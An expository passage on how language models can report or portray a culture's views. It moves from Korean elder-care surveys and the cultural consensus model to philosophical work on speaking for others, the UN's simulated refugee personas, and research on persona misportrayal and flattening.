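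None of these surveys asked whether it is wrong to put a parent in a care home. A son could think that the family alone should support his mother and still pay for an excellent care home, while his sister could want the state to share the burden by sending a nurse to the house. A health ministry survey asked older people who receive care at home under the public insurance scheme where they wanted to live. Seven in ten wanted to stay at home even if their health got worse, about 20 percentage points more than three years earlier, according to Edaily's report on older people's wish for home care (2026). This preference rose while fewer Koreans put the whole duty on the family. The survey left out people who had already moved into a care home, who might have answered differently.

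What people say should happen also differs from what they do. Among those aged 40 to 64, 64.4 percent told the Social Survey in 2024 that couples should share housework equally, but only 22.1 percent said they did. There may well be a similar gap over who nurses a parent, but answers to the question about responsibility can't show it.

A model could report this briefly: "In a 2024 government survey, 65 percent of South Koreans aged 40 to 64 said that family, government and society should share responsibility for ageing parents. About 17 percent said the family alone should be responsible. The survey had no question about care homes." This answer gives the date, the group and the question, which a generic statement leaves out. The 2026 survey covered the family again, so a model with search should check it for a newer figure before using this one.

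### Testing whether members share an answer

In the surveys, people are respondents, who report what they themselves think. An ethnographer often treats people as informants and asks them what the local rule is. There may be only a handful of informants, and they may disagree. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, offered a mathematical way to decide whom to believe. They mention the dispute over Margaret Mead's work in Samoa as a reminder that anthropologists needed such a method.

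Their method, the cultural consensus model, relies on the observation that people who know a subject agree about it more than people who don't. If a researcher who knows nothing about tennis asks people about its rules, the tennis players will agree with each other more than the non-players do, because they are drawing on the same rules. The researcher can therefore tell from the pattern of agreement who knows the game, and then use their answers to work out the rules.

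Suppose each question has L possible answers, one of which is correct in that culture. An informant's competence, D, is the probability that they know the correct answer. Informants who don't know it guess, and a guess is right one time in L. So the probability of a correct answer is

D + (1 − D)/L

For a yes-or-no question L is 2, and an informant with a competence of 0.8 answers correctly with probability 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9.

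The researcher can't calculate D from this, because that would require knowing the correct answers. But the researcher can count how often two informants give the same answer. Both know the correct answer with probability D₁ × D₂, and then they always match. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and they match one time in L. If M is the proportion of questions on which they match, then

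M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

which rearranges to

D₁D₂ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1)

Two informants' agreement, corrected for guessing, equals the product of their competences. Suppose two informants give the same answer to 82 percent of a long list of yes-or-no questions. Corrected for guessing, their agreement is (2 × 0.82 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.64. If they are equally competent, each has a competence of 0.8.

The two informants may not be equally competent, though, and we can't tell from their agreement alone. Adding a third informant makes three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown competences. If the corrected agreements are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, the only competences that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. With more informants there are more equations than unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that fit them best.

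The remaining step is to infer the correct answers. Suppose four informants each have a competence of 0.7, so each answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.85. Three say yes and one says no. If yes is correct, the probability of this split is 0.85³ × 0.15, or about 0.092. If no is correct, it is 0.15³ × 0.85, or about 0.003. The split is about 32 times as likely if yes is correct, so a researcher who began with even odds should give yes a probability of about 0.97. If two informants had said yes and two had said no, the odds would have stayed even.

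When informants differ in competence, the more competent ones count for more. For yes-or-no questions, each answer gets a weight equal to the natural logarithm of (1 + D)/(1 − D), where D is the informant's competence. One informant with a competence of 0.9 therefore outweighs seven with a competence of 0.2, who would win a simple vote.

Romney and colleagues tried this on a general knowledge quiz, where they could check the results. They gave 40 true-or-false questions to 41 students in the student union of the University of California, Irvine. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. The method also recovered every correct answer but one. With only four students, two of whom had rather low competence, it still got 37 of the 40 right.

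With the full group, the method made one mistake, about the film *Spartacus*. Most students believed that its star was called Burton, so the method gave Burton as the answer. It can only recover what a group agrees on, which is a fault in a film quiz but is exactly what a reporter on a culture wants to know. The "correct" answer about care homes would likewise be the one Koreans share, whether or not it is morally right.

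### What the model assumes

The model assumes that one answer key applies to all the informants. It also assumes that they answer independently, so that they agree because they know the same thing rather than because they conferred or copied. Finally, it assumes that each informant's competence is the same on every question, although in simulations it worked well even when questions differed in difficulty.

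Romney and colleagues test the first assumption with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many correlations. If everyone shares one answer key, a single quantity, competence, should explain nearly all the agreement between pairs of informants. The first factor should therefore be several times as large as the second, and every informant should have a positive score on it. If the group contains two camps with different answers, there will be a second large factor or some negative scores.

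Weller interviewed people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases, and their answers passed the test on one question but failed it on another. When 24 people sorted the diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variation and the second only 8 percent. All 24 agreed that measles was contagious and that arthritis wasn't. But when 23 people said whether each disease needed a hot or a cold remedy, the first two factors explained 23 and 20 percent, and 11 scores on the first factor were negative. Romney and colleagues looked for a separate group that shared the hot-cold beliefs and didn't find one. They concluded that the informants had no coherent set of hot-cold beliefs, even though many writers had treated such beliefs as part of Latin American culture.

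So "Guatemalans believe that some illnesses need hot remedies" would have been a poor report, at least for this town, if it meant that people agreed about which illnesses those were. Everyone there could say which diseases were hot and which were cold, so an interviewer who stopped after one fluent informant would have had a complete list, but the next informant would have disagreed with much of it.

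Differences between informants are less reliable than answers that a group shares. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* discusses a finding by Weller that calls into question whether competence scores reflect real differences in knowledge. In the Guatemalan data on contagion, competences averaged 0.82, with a spread of 0.11. Under the model's assumptions, luck alone would produce a spread of about 0.11 on 27 yes-or-no questions even if everybody knew the same amount, so it would be rash to use these scores to name the best informant in that town.

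Romney and colleagues say that the method isn't meant for preferences, where each person may properly have a different answer. If an interviewer asks Koreans "Would you put your mother in a home?", the consensus model would count a daughter who says yes as less competent than a neighbour who gives the usual answer, even though the daughter isn't mistaken about Korean culture. The question "Would people around here criticise a daughter who did?" suits the method better, because she can answer it accurately even if she thinks the critics are wrong.

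A researcher could ask 20 people in Daegu to judge 30 such cases, including a father with advanced dementia, a widow who can still cook, and a couple whose only son lives in Canada. If a single factor explained the answers, a model could report a local norm and say which cases violate it. If two factors were about equally large, there would be no single norm to report, and the researcher would want to know whether people divided by age, by religion or by whether they had nursed someone.

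### Why repeated answers from one model don't count as many informants

If a developer asked a language model the same questions 20 times instead of interviewing 20 people in Daegu, the answers would break the assumption of independence, because they would all come from the same training. The wording and sometimes the conclusions would vary, but if the model had learned from old textbooks that Koreans condemn care homes, it would tend to repeat that error each time.

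If four independent informants with a competence of 0.7 all say yes, the probability that yes is correct is above 0.999. If the four are really one informant answering four times, the probability is only 0.85, because the repeated answers add no information. A researcher who treated those answers as independent would be almost certain without good reason.

Factor analysis wouldn't reveal the mistake. Nearly identical answers agree on almost everything, so a single factor explains them very well, and the method gives each one a competence close to 1. If a model is wrong in the same way every time, its answers would be scored like those of a panel of experts. The ten web pages that all go back to Griaule have the same problem, although they at least had different authors, while these answers all come from one model.

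Using several models helps somewhat, but they were trained on much of the same text, so they share some of their errors. Asking a model the same question repeatedly still shows how stable its answer is. If the answer is "most Koreans disapprove" six times and "most Koreans accept it" four times, the user should not rely on either.

### How well models know the spread of opinion

Models are trained on many surveys and a great deal of text by the people who answer them, so a model might still be able to estimate how opinion is divided. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers with real survey results.

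In an early test, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys and compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the percentage of people in each country who had chosen it. Without further instructions, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the model's answers moved closer to that country's, though they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

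The model also often put nearly all its probability on one answer when people were divided. A report based on those probabilities would present a population split 55 to 45 as unanimous. The model is now very old, so its scores are only of historical interest, but later researchers had to deal with the same problem.

The probability a model assigns to an answer may be a poor guide to what it knows about a group. Someone who knows that a country is split 55 to 45 will still give the majority answer every time if asked for the most likely one. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, therefore compared three ways of measuring this knowledge: reading off the model's probabilities, asking it to produce a series of answers as if from members of a group, and asking it to state the percentages. The models were more accurate when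 they stated the percentages than when they simulated members' answers.

This favors reporting. "About two-thirds would say this and a fifth would say that" is a report, while a series of imagined answers is closer to speaking as members of the group, and a model that does that tends to lose the differences between them. A user who wants to know how Koreans divide on a question is therefore better off asking the model for the split than asking it to play a hundred Koreans and counting the answers. However, Meister and colleagues tested American groups, and there is far more English text about them than about people in North Jeolla.

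A broader test, *SimBench* (Hu and colleagues, 2025), combined 20 datasets of human answers and choices from many countries and asked models to predict how each group's answers were distributed. The best model scored about 41 on a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason did not help. The training used to turn a text predictor into an assistant improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where people were divided.

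That last result is awkward, because people mostly look up the spread of opinion when they suspect there is one. But scores in *SimBench* correlated strongly with models' scores on a hard test of general knowledge, and the leading models of late 2026 know considerably more than those of 2025, so they have probably improved at this too. It is harder to guess how much they have improved on divided questions if assistant training made models worse at them.

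None of these tests measures whether a model flags outdated figures. A model could match the 1998 Korean survey closely and still mislead someone who asked about Korea in 2026. If a survey has covered a question, the model should look up the figure and give its date rather than estimate. If no survey has covered it, as with whether care homes are wrong, the model can offer an estimate as long as it says so: "I don't know of a survey on this. Based on related ones, I'd guess that Koreans are divided, with more acceptance when the parent has severe dementia." An exact figure such as "58 percent disapprove" would be worse, because readers would assume it came from a survey.

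## Speaking for a culture: what gives anyone the standing to do it

Suppose a new survey found that 90 percent of Koreans think children should nurse their parents at home. A model could report the figure, but it would have no right to tell a hospital in Los Angeles, "We Koreans won't accept a care home for our parents," because no Koreans asked it to answer for them. That statement implies both that Koreans hold this view and that the model may speak for them, and a survey can support only the first claim.

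The difference is clearest when a statement commits somebody to something. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, give the example of a drug company's spokesperson who says that its vaccine was 95 percent effective in a trial. The company has then made that assertion and has to defend it. If a laboratory technician said the same thing at a party, it would be just as true, but the company would not have asserted it.

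Townsend and Lupin set three conditions for speaking for a group. First, the group must have authorised the speaker, though this can happen informally, as when someone starts speaking for the neighbours and none of them objects. Second, the speaker must intend to speak for the group. A rock star isn't speaking for fans she doesn't know exist, even if they have resolved to live by everything she says. Third, the audience must recognise the words as the group's own.

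These conditions apply to a delegate who says "we". Townsend and Lupin treat speaking as a member of a group separately, because a member who expresses the group's outlook doesn't bind anyone else. A model playing a Korean daughter is closer to such a member than to a delegate, unless its audience takes the daughter's answer as the Korean position.

Audiences do make that mistake with real people. In Uganda, organisations consulting local people about a forest programme divided them into groups such as bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders. They invited "representatives" whom those groups had not chosen. A charcoal dealer at such a meeting could describe the trade but had no mandate to agree to anything for the other dealers.

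### Alcoff's argument

The philosopher Linda Alcoff made the best-known case that who is speaking matters even when what they say is right. *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) begins with three true stories. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote first-person stories as a Native woman. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked her to move aside, and she agreed. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush declared that the people of Panama wanted their ruler, Manuel Noriega, out, and went on to plan an invasion. A well-known theorist, invited to speak on the politics of postmodernism, said that as a white man he couldn't speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives. He lectured on architecture instead, which disappointed an audience that included many women and people of colour.

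Alcoff's argument has two premises. The first is that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether listeners believe them, so research is necessary but not sufficient. The second is that social positions are not politically equal, and that privileged people who speak on behalf of less privileged ones have often strengthened the oppression they meant to oppose.

The Panama case shows how the premises work together. Bush repeated, almost word for word, the Panamanian opposition's charge against Noriega. But in Alcoff's view, the same charge from an American president made the United States look like the defender of democracy in Latin America and obscured its record of violence there.

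Alcoff also holds that a speaker's position affects whether a claim is true, since truth depends on meaning and meaning depends partly on who is talking to whom. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because who says that Noriega annulled the election has no effect on whether he did. But the case for standing requires only that the same true sentence can do harm or good depending on who says it.

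Alcoff rejects the rule that people should speak only for groups they belong to. She is Panamanian and white American and belongs to several groups without fitting easily into any of them, so the rule wouldn't tell her whom she may speak for. She also rejects speaking only for oneself. Doing so abandons people who need an advocate, and what people say about themselves affects others anyway. In a support group for incest survivors, for example, one woman might describe what her brother did as harmless play and add that this is only her own truth. That could still make it harder for another woman in the group to keep believing that her own brother had harmed her.

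A model that answered the care-home question with "I can only give my own view" would have the same problem, since a daughter in Busan may judge herself by that view. Alcoff's point about abandoning people is weaker here, because a model that declines to advocate for them can still quote them.

Alcoff would not accept that quoting people completely avoids speaking for them, though. She argues that speaking about people and speaking for them are hard to separate, because both involve deciding what those people need and who they are. She is right that every report selects and interprets. Even so, an attributed report is easier to challenge than an unattributed "we", because it names someone readers can look up and disagree with.

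Alcoff suggests that people who are thinking of speaking for others examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whom they will be accountable to, and what effects their words will have. A developer can ask the same questions about a model's answers.

Alcoff thinks the urge to always be the one who speaks is often a wish for control, and that speakers should resist it long enough to examine it. Developers train models to respond to nearly everything, so a model may produce a "Korean position" merely because someone typed a question. A report on Korean views, or the name of a Korean organisation to ask, would often have served the user better.

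Alcoff criticizes speakers who open with a few autobiographical facts as a disclaimer and leave listeners to work out why those facts matter. "As an AI, I don't have a culture" is a disclaimer of this kind. "The accounts I found are by adult children, so I don't know what the residents think" is more useful because it shows what is probably missing.

Being accountable to others is harder for a model, because it can accept a correction in one conversation and repeat the error to the next user.

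Alcoff gives most weight to the effects of speech, and her final test is whether it will help empower oppressed people. That test suits Guatemala or Panama better than a Korean family choosing a care home, where the daughter, her brothers and her mother may have different interests and it isn't obvious who is oppressed.

### Rigoberta Menchú and David Stoll

Alcoff's main example of someone who spoke for others effectively was Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' Maya woman from Guatemala. Her father had died in a fire in 1980 when police stormed the Spanish embassy in Guatemala City, which protesters were occupying. The army had killed her mother and a brother, and Menchú travelled abroad to tell people about the massacres. In her testimony, *I, Rigoberta Menchú*, she presented her life as the story of all poor Guatemalans, although the country's Indigenous communities speak different languages and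 have different customs. Landowners and the government had paid interpreters to mistranslate the K'iche', and she learned Spanish partly so that her people would no longer need interpreters.

The book sold more than 500,000 copies and became a regular part of college courses, according to Publishers Weekly's *Nobel Winner Rejects Unjust Allegations That She Lied* (1999). It also helped Menchú win the Nobel Peace Prize. Then the American anthropologist David Stoll conducted about 120 interviews for a book that disputed parts of her story, and a New York Times reporter found Guatemalans who also disputed those parts.

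Salon (1999) listed the main allegations against Menchú. She had described wealthy landowners and the government trying to drive her father off his land, but numerous Guatemalans said the dispute was a long-running family feud. She had claimed to be self-taught, but had a middle-school education. She had also described watching a brother starve to death, although he had died years before she was born. Menchú rejected the allegations.

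Menchú spoke as both informant and respondent in the same sentences. She can't have watched the death of a brother who died before she was born, so she was wrong as a respondent, but as an informant she could still have been right that children in families like hers died of hunger, which Alcoff calls a common occurrence. Sando, Anderson and colleagues (1999) write in *Rigoberta Menchú Tum*, a biographical page by University of Minnesota contributors, that it is unclear whether her early childhood experiences are her own or represent her people. Readers who wanted to know what had happened to her needed to know which.

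If the neighbours saw the land dispute as a family feud and Menchú saw it as a struggle between Indians and landowners, then she was speaking for people who would have told the story differently. She had a better claim to speak than any foreigner because she was K'iche', but that didn't mean her neighbours agreed with her account.

Stoll didn't relay those neighbours' views neutrally either, since he chose whom to interview and which answers to use. Some of the interviews came from areas that Cindy Forster's *Rigoberta Menchú*, an article defending Menchú, calls Guatemala's scorched-earth zones. People who had lived through an army campaign might have had good reasons to be careful about what they told a visitor. Even if all of Stoll's corrections to Menchú's life story were right, they wouldn't show that the massacres didn't happen.

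Stoll also blamed the readers. In a passage quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Truth and Consequences*, he wrote that books like Menchú's tell many academics "what they want to hear". His critics could say that his own book did the same for the conservative commentators who took it up.

The dispute was possible because Menchú was a real person with a village, a school and a brother whose death people remembered. If a model writes "They drove us off our land" as an imagined Maya woman, no neighbour can contradict its account of her childhood. This removes one way readers could have found out that the fictional testimony was misleading, though they may think it makes the testimony safer.

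### Portraits and proxies

In *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak (1988) separates two meanings of the English word "represent". She describes the contrast as one "between a proxy and a portrait" and takes it from Karl Marx's German, which has a verb for each meaning. *Vertreten* means to act in someone's place, as a lawyer does, and *darstellen* means to depict someone, as a painter does.

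Marx wrote that French peasants with small farms in the mid-nineteenth century "cannot represent themselves; they must be represented". Millions of families lived in much the same way, so an observer could describe them as a class, but they had no organisation through which to pursue their interests. Louis Napoleon became their representative and, in Marx's account, also their master. Even an accurate description of the peasants would not have shown them how to remove him.

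Spivak was criticising a published conversation between the philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze. They declined to speak for the oppressed, saying that the masses know their situation perfectly well and can describe it themselves. Spivak objected that intellectuals who say this obscure their own role, since they still decide whose experience to present and how. Similarly, a model that answers the care-home question by "letting Koreans speak" through five quotations still chooses which quotations to include.

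Spivak also doubted that people would be heard if intellectuals stood aside. Her example was Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. In Spivak's reading, Bhaduri timed her death to her period so that nobody could attribute it to an illicit pregnancy. Decades later, her own nieces put it down to illicit love. In her dismay, Spivak wrote that the subaltern, meaning someone cut off from every route to power, cannot speak. She called that "an inadvisable remark" in a later book, *Critique of Postcolonial Reason*. Bhaduri had in a sense spoken, and her family had failed to understand her.

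Following Spivak, Alcoff prefers speaking with people to speaking for them, in a dialogue where they can answer back. A model can have such a dialogue with a Korean user, who may well tell it that it is wrong. But when a German user asks about Koreans, usually no Korean is in the conversation to correct the model.

A model that plays an imagined Korean daughter is portraying a character, which requires no mandate from Koreans. Problems start when someone uses the portrayal as a proxy for real people, for instance when the Los Angeles hospital reads the daughter's answers and decides it no longer needs to meet Korean families.

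### How an audience appoints a representative

In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin studies informal political representatives, who speak or act for a group on public matters although no election or similar procedure selected them. She argues that an audience can give someone this role by treating them as having it. The audience might attribute the person's statements to the group, consider the person a credible source on the group's values, rely on their word to learn what members want, or invite them to stand in for the members at a meeting.

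Booker T. Washington became a representative of Black Americans because the organisers of an exposition, a former governor and President Theodore Roosevelt treated him as one. A speaker can become a representative without the group's approval and without intending to. Salkin calls speakers who don't know about the role, or don't want it, "conscripted".

Townsend and Lupin objected to an earlier version of this account. They argued that if audiences decide who represents a group, a government could get a village's consent by talking only to the villagers willing to give it.

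Salkin's book partly answers them. Someone becomes a representative in fact when an audience treats them as one, but only the group can authorise that person to make concessions on its behalf. Much of the disagreement is about the word "representative". Salkin explains how someone comes to influence what others believe about a group, while Townsend and Lupin explain when the group itself has spoken. A model can easily have that influence when the group has not spoken.

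Salkin's theory is about individuals and groups, so a model may not strictly qualify as a representative. But the four kinds of treatment require nothing of the representative, and people already treat models in at least two of these ways. They consider models credible about a culture and rely on them to learn what its members want. This can happen even if the model only reports. The hospital could receive an accurate, dated survey figure and still use it instead of asking the families.

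Salkin therefore places duties on audiences too. They shouldn't treat someone as speaking for a group unless they have good reason to think that the person knows enough, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorisation. They must also have overcome any presumption against using that person. A model might know enough about some subjects. Its willingness means little, because it will usually adopt whatever role the prompt describes, and the hospital has no good reason to assume that Korean families would authorise it. By Salkin's test, the hospital should ask the families, and a good model would suggest that.

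Salkin says that representatives of oppressed or marginalised groups have particular duties to the people they represent: to consult them, be transparent with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. Even human representatives often fail at this, and the group has little recourse because it cannot impeach someone it did not elect, as Salkin points out in an interview, Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*.

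A group has even less control over a model that speaks for it. Black Americans who disagreed with Washington could argue with him in print, as W. E. B. Du Bois did, and Washington had to go on living among people who had read the criticism. Koreans who dislike what a model says in their name can complain to its developer, which can retrain or withdraw the model. Public pressure sometimes makes this work, but the decision belongs to a company that Koreans didn't choose.

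Salkin accepts that a non-member may be the better representative of a group when its members can't be present, when speaking would burden or endanger them, when the audience would discount what they said, or when the group asks for an outsider. Undocumented immigrants, for example, may risk deportation by speaking publicly. A model can retell a painful story without strain and can't be deported, so sparing vulnerable people these harms looks like the best argument for letting a model speak for them.

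### Amina and Abdalla

A research centre at the United Nations University tried something like this in 2025. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, introduced Ask Amina, a simulated refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and Ask Abdalla, a fictional commander of the Rapid Support Forces, one of the armed groups fighting in Sudan. Language models generated the characters' answers from material about the setting collected by other AI systems, which Albrecht called "anthropologist agents".

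Amina appeared on screen as a woman in a blue blazer. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, the avatar told a reporter that it had fled Al Junaynah in June 2023 and was trying to keep its children safe. It described the journey as terrifying.

Albrecht saw possible uses in rapid assessments of people's needs and in simulated conversations with people who are hard for aid workers to reach. United Nations University pointed to weaknesses in the usual methods. Interpreters can be biased, and refugees may give misleading answers to aid workers who control access to essential supplies.

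When the centre presented the personas at a workshop, aid practitioners and mediators criticised them. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees can tell their own stories. Albrecht told 404 Media that the team wasn't proposing the personas as a solution for the United Nations. "We're just playing around with the concept," he said. His colleague Eleonore Fournier-Tombs said organisations everywhere are under pressure to adopt AI, so the UN needs to start working through the ethical problems.

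Albrecht's defence is reasonable for a workshop experiment, where everybody knows Amina is a portrait, but it doesn't cover rapid assessments. An agency that asked Amina whether the camp needed water or medicine more urgently would be using the portrait as a proxy for the residents without giving them a say, even if the persona's answer was accurate.

The argument about interpreters and misleading answers is also weaker than it looks. Much of the writing about such camps probably comes from interviews that refugees gave through interpreters to people with supplies to hand out, so a persona built from it would inherit the distortions. A refugee who hides something from an aid worker may also be protecting herself. Amina can't withhold information on her behalf, and an agency that consults the avatar takes away the refugee's choice about what to tell.

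Risk of exposure, one of Salkin's reasons for using a non-member, might still apply to a refugee who has seen a militia commit murder. But an aid worker can protect her by writing down her account without her name, and can keep the words hers by letting her approve the text.

Abdalla is a different case because the persona was meant to let mediators practise for negotiations, and few people would say that they need an armed group's permission to rehearse. Nobody would expect the group to stop fighting because Abdalla agreed to a ceasefire. Lack of consent is a more serious objection when a group has little power, and when someone will act on the simulation instead of asking the group's members.

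### Bush Legend

The presenter of the "Bush Legend" videos, which became controversial in January 2026, said very little about the culture he appeared to come from. The short videos on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok showed an Aboriginal man called Jarren, sometimes in body paint, presenting facts about Australian animals. The accounts had nearly 200,000 followers, many of whom seem to have believed that Jarren was real.

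The host was AI-generated. *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (Guenzler, 2026) identified the person running the accounts as Keagan Mason, a South African living in New Zealand. So a person had used AI to create the character, rather than a model adopting an Aboriginal identity by itself. Mason sold subscriptions at $2.99 a month, and filters on the pages automatically deleted comments saying the videos were AI-generated. According to NITV's *No Mob, No Country*, the pages' descriptions did mention AI visuals, but viewers scrolling through videos could easily miss this.

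When criticism grew, Mason had Jarren reply, "I'm not here to represent any culture or group." On Townsend and Lupin's account this was true, because Jarren spoke for nobody without authority or intention. On Salkin's account he might still have spoken for Aboriginal people, because viewers could treat him as a source on them despite the denial.

A person's sincere denial can also fail. Townsend and Lupin describe an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia, under the pseudonym Jay, who kept telling colleagues that he didn't represent Aboriginal people and that they should go out and ask them. His colleagues still treated his opinions as the Indigenous perspective, and he eventually began responding to their questions with a blank face. Unlike Mason, who had chosen how Jarren looked, Jay had done nothing to invite this treatment.

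Tamika Worrell, who teaches Indigenous studies at Macquarie University, asked why the creator insisted on the likeness of an Aboriginal man if the videos were only about animals. Her Live Science essay, *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*, also describes comments that praised Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people. Better fact-checking wouldn't have prevented those comments, because a fact about a kangaroo is equally true whoever presents it. Alcoff asks speakers to consider this kind of effect.

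Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, told NITV that the account "takes space from real First Nations voices". That is plausible when creators compete for attention and subscriptions, but nobody has measured how many viewers real Indigenous rangers lost to it.

Janke has also said that AI has no kinship, no connection to Country and no cultural obligation, and so can't respect the rules about who may share certain stories, images or language. Where such rules exist, being Aboriginal doesn't by itself entitle someone to tell a story. A model could break these rules even if it retold the story accurately.

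### What a community's consent could change

Albrecht recommends that affected communities help govern any persona that represents them, with the authority to approve or modify what it says. This would give them some of what Mason's critics found missing. But someone has to decide who counts as the community, and the consultations in Uganda show how badly that can go when the organisers choose.

The standing to speak for a culture is easier to establish through an existing institution. Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes. It asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It controls the recordings under a licence that is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and limits their use to projects that benefit Māori. A speaker who objects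 to how the recordings are used can complain to an organisation that answers to the five iwi.

This gives a community control over its data and over what others build with it, but it doesn't give a machine the right to state Māori opinions. Speech recognition doesn't need that right because it only writes down what somebody has said. A person who reads phrases into a microphone so that computers can understand her language hasn't agreed to let a chatbot answer for her on how to treat the elderly, and she would have to be asked about that separately.

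South Korea has about fifty million people and no body that could authorise anyone to state their view of care homes. The government can speak for the state, but it can't tell a model what daughters feel. A developer can't get consent from a group that large for a model to say "we" on behalf of Koreans in general, even if it tries.

A smaller body could give narrower consent. Suppose a Korean seniors' association in Los Angeles debates care homes, votes on a statement and asks a hospital to let its chatbot pass the statement on. The chatbot could then say, "The association's members voted in March to ask that families be consulted before any transfer to a care home." The association could later reword or withdraw the statement.

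Authorisation would not remove all of the difficulty. Alcoff, who once asked her partner to speak for her in a hospital delivery room, points out that even a chosen representative has to interpret what the other person wants, unless they are reading out a prepared text. The association's chatbot would therefore be safest reading out a prepared statement. If a nurse asked it whether the members would accept a transfer when a patient has severe dementia, and the statement didn't cover dementia, the chatbot should say so and give her the association's phone number.

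## Speaking as a member of a culture: how accurate models are

A model doesn't need anyone's authorisation to play an imagined Korean daughter, but a nurse or researcher who wants to learn from the character needs its answers to resemble those of real Korean daughters. Researchers can test the resemblance by prompting a model to answer as someone with a particular identity and comparing its answers with those of people who have that identity.

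In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models' answers with those of group members and with those of outsiders asked to imitate them. They call it misportrayal when a model playing a member of a group answers more like the outsiders than like the members.

### Members, imitators and models

The study covered 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders imitated a member, for a total of 3,200 participants. The researchers also told four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers to each question. They ran the models in July and August 2023.

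One question asked about life in the group, such as "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" Two asked for political opinions on topics where that part of a person's identity makes the most difference. Others asked for judgements, such as whether a message was toxic. People and models answered in their own words.

To compare the answers, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They first removed words such as "woman", so that two answers wouldn't match just because both named the group. For every model answer, they found the closest answer by a member and the closest imitation by an outsider, and checked which was closer on average. They used this measure and five others on four models, which gave 24 comparisons for each question. The table shows in how many of these the model was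 significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Persona | Question about life in the group | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | No majority | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | No majority | 26 of 48 |

Wang and colleagues report no such majority for Black people, Asian people, Millennials or Baby Boomers. They found no misportrayal on the judgement tasks, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers. Misportrayal was common but not universal, and one of the clearest cases involved a majority group.

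When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A real person with impaired vision would more likely talk about immigration itself. A model may be making the same mistake when it plays a Korean woman and brings up Confucius in its first sentence about care homes.

One reason for caution about these results is that members and imitators did not differ significantly for many identities, so a persona could hardly be much closer to one group than the other. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, which makes the lack of misportrayal there more informative.

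The other reason is that some participants seem to have used a language model to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers and judged that a model had written 8 of the 100 imitations of women but none of the women's own answers. For non-binary people, the researcher attributed 6 imitations and 2 of the group's own answers to a model. The researchers had no reliable way to remove model-written answers, and imitations written by a model will resemble a model's answers. Some of the misportrayal of these two groups may therefore be an artefact.

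### Why personas sound like outsiders and like each other

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the fact that text rarely records its author's identity. A woman in Daegu who blogs about her mother doesn't start with "As a Korean woman", and Koreans writing for one another often call Korea simply "our country". The words "Korean woman" appear mostly in text about being Korean, which may well be written by a foreigner. A persona prompt that uses those words therefore draws more on writing about the group than on writing by its members.

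This would explain why the White persona did so badly. White Americans seldom mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, so other people write much of the text that does mention it. Outsiders also often write about non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the results and didn't examine the training data.

If this explanation is right, a name should work better than a label, because authors' names often appear next to what they write. The researchers replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those that real Black men and women gave, but didn't fully match them. Names helped less for White men and women. They can't help where they don't reveal the identity, as with impaired vision. They can also be ambiguous, since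 a Korean surname could belong to someone in Busan or to an American whose grandparents came from there.

The same study also found flattening, the loss of differences of opinion within a group. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than people did by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers onto five-point scales, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually covered only three points. When answering as non-binary people, the models repeatedly described others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant reported using both "he" and "they".

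Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing the likeliest text. This is only part of the story. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who write about some question say yes and 40 percent say no. If a model gives "yes" a probability of p, the standard pretraining objective penalises it on average by

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

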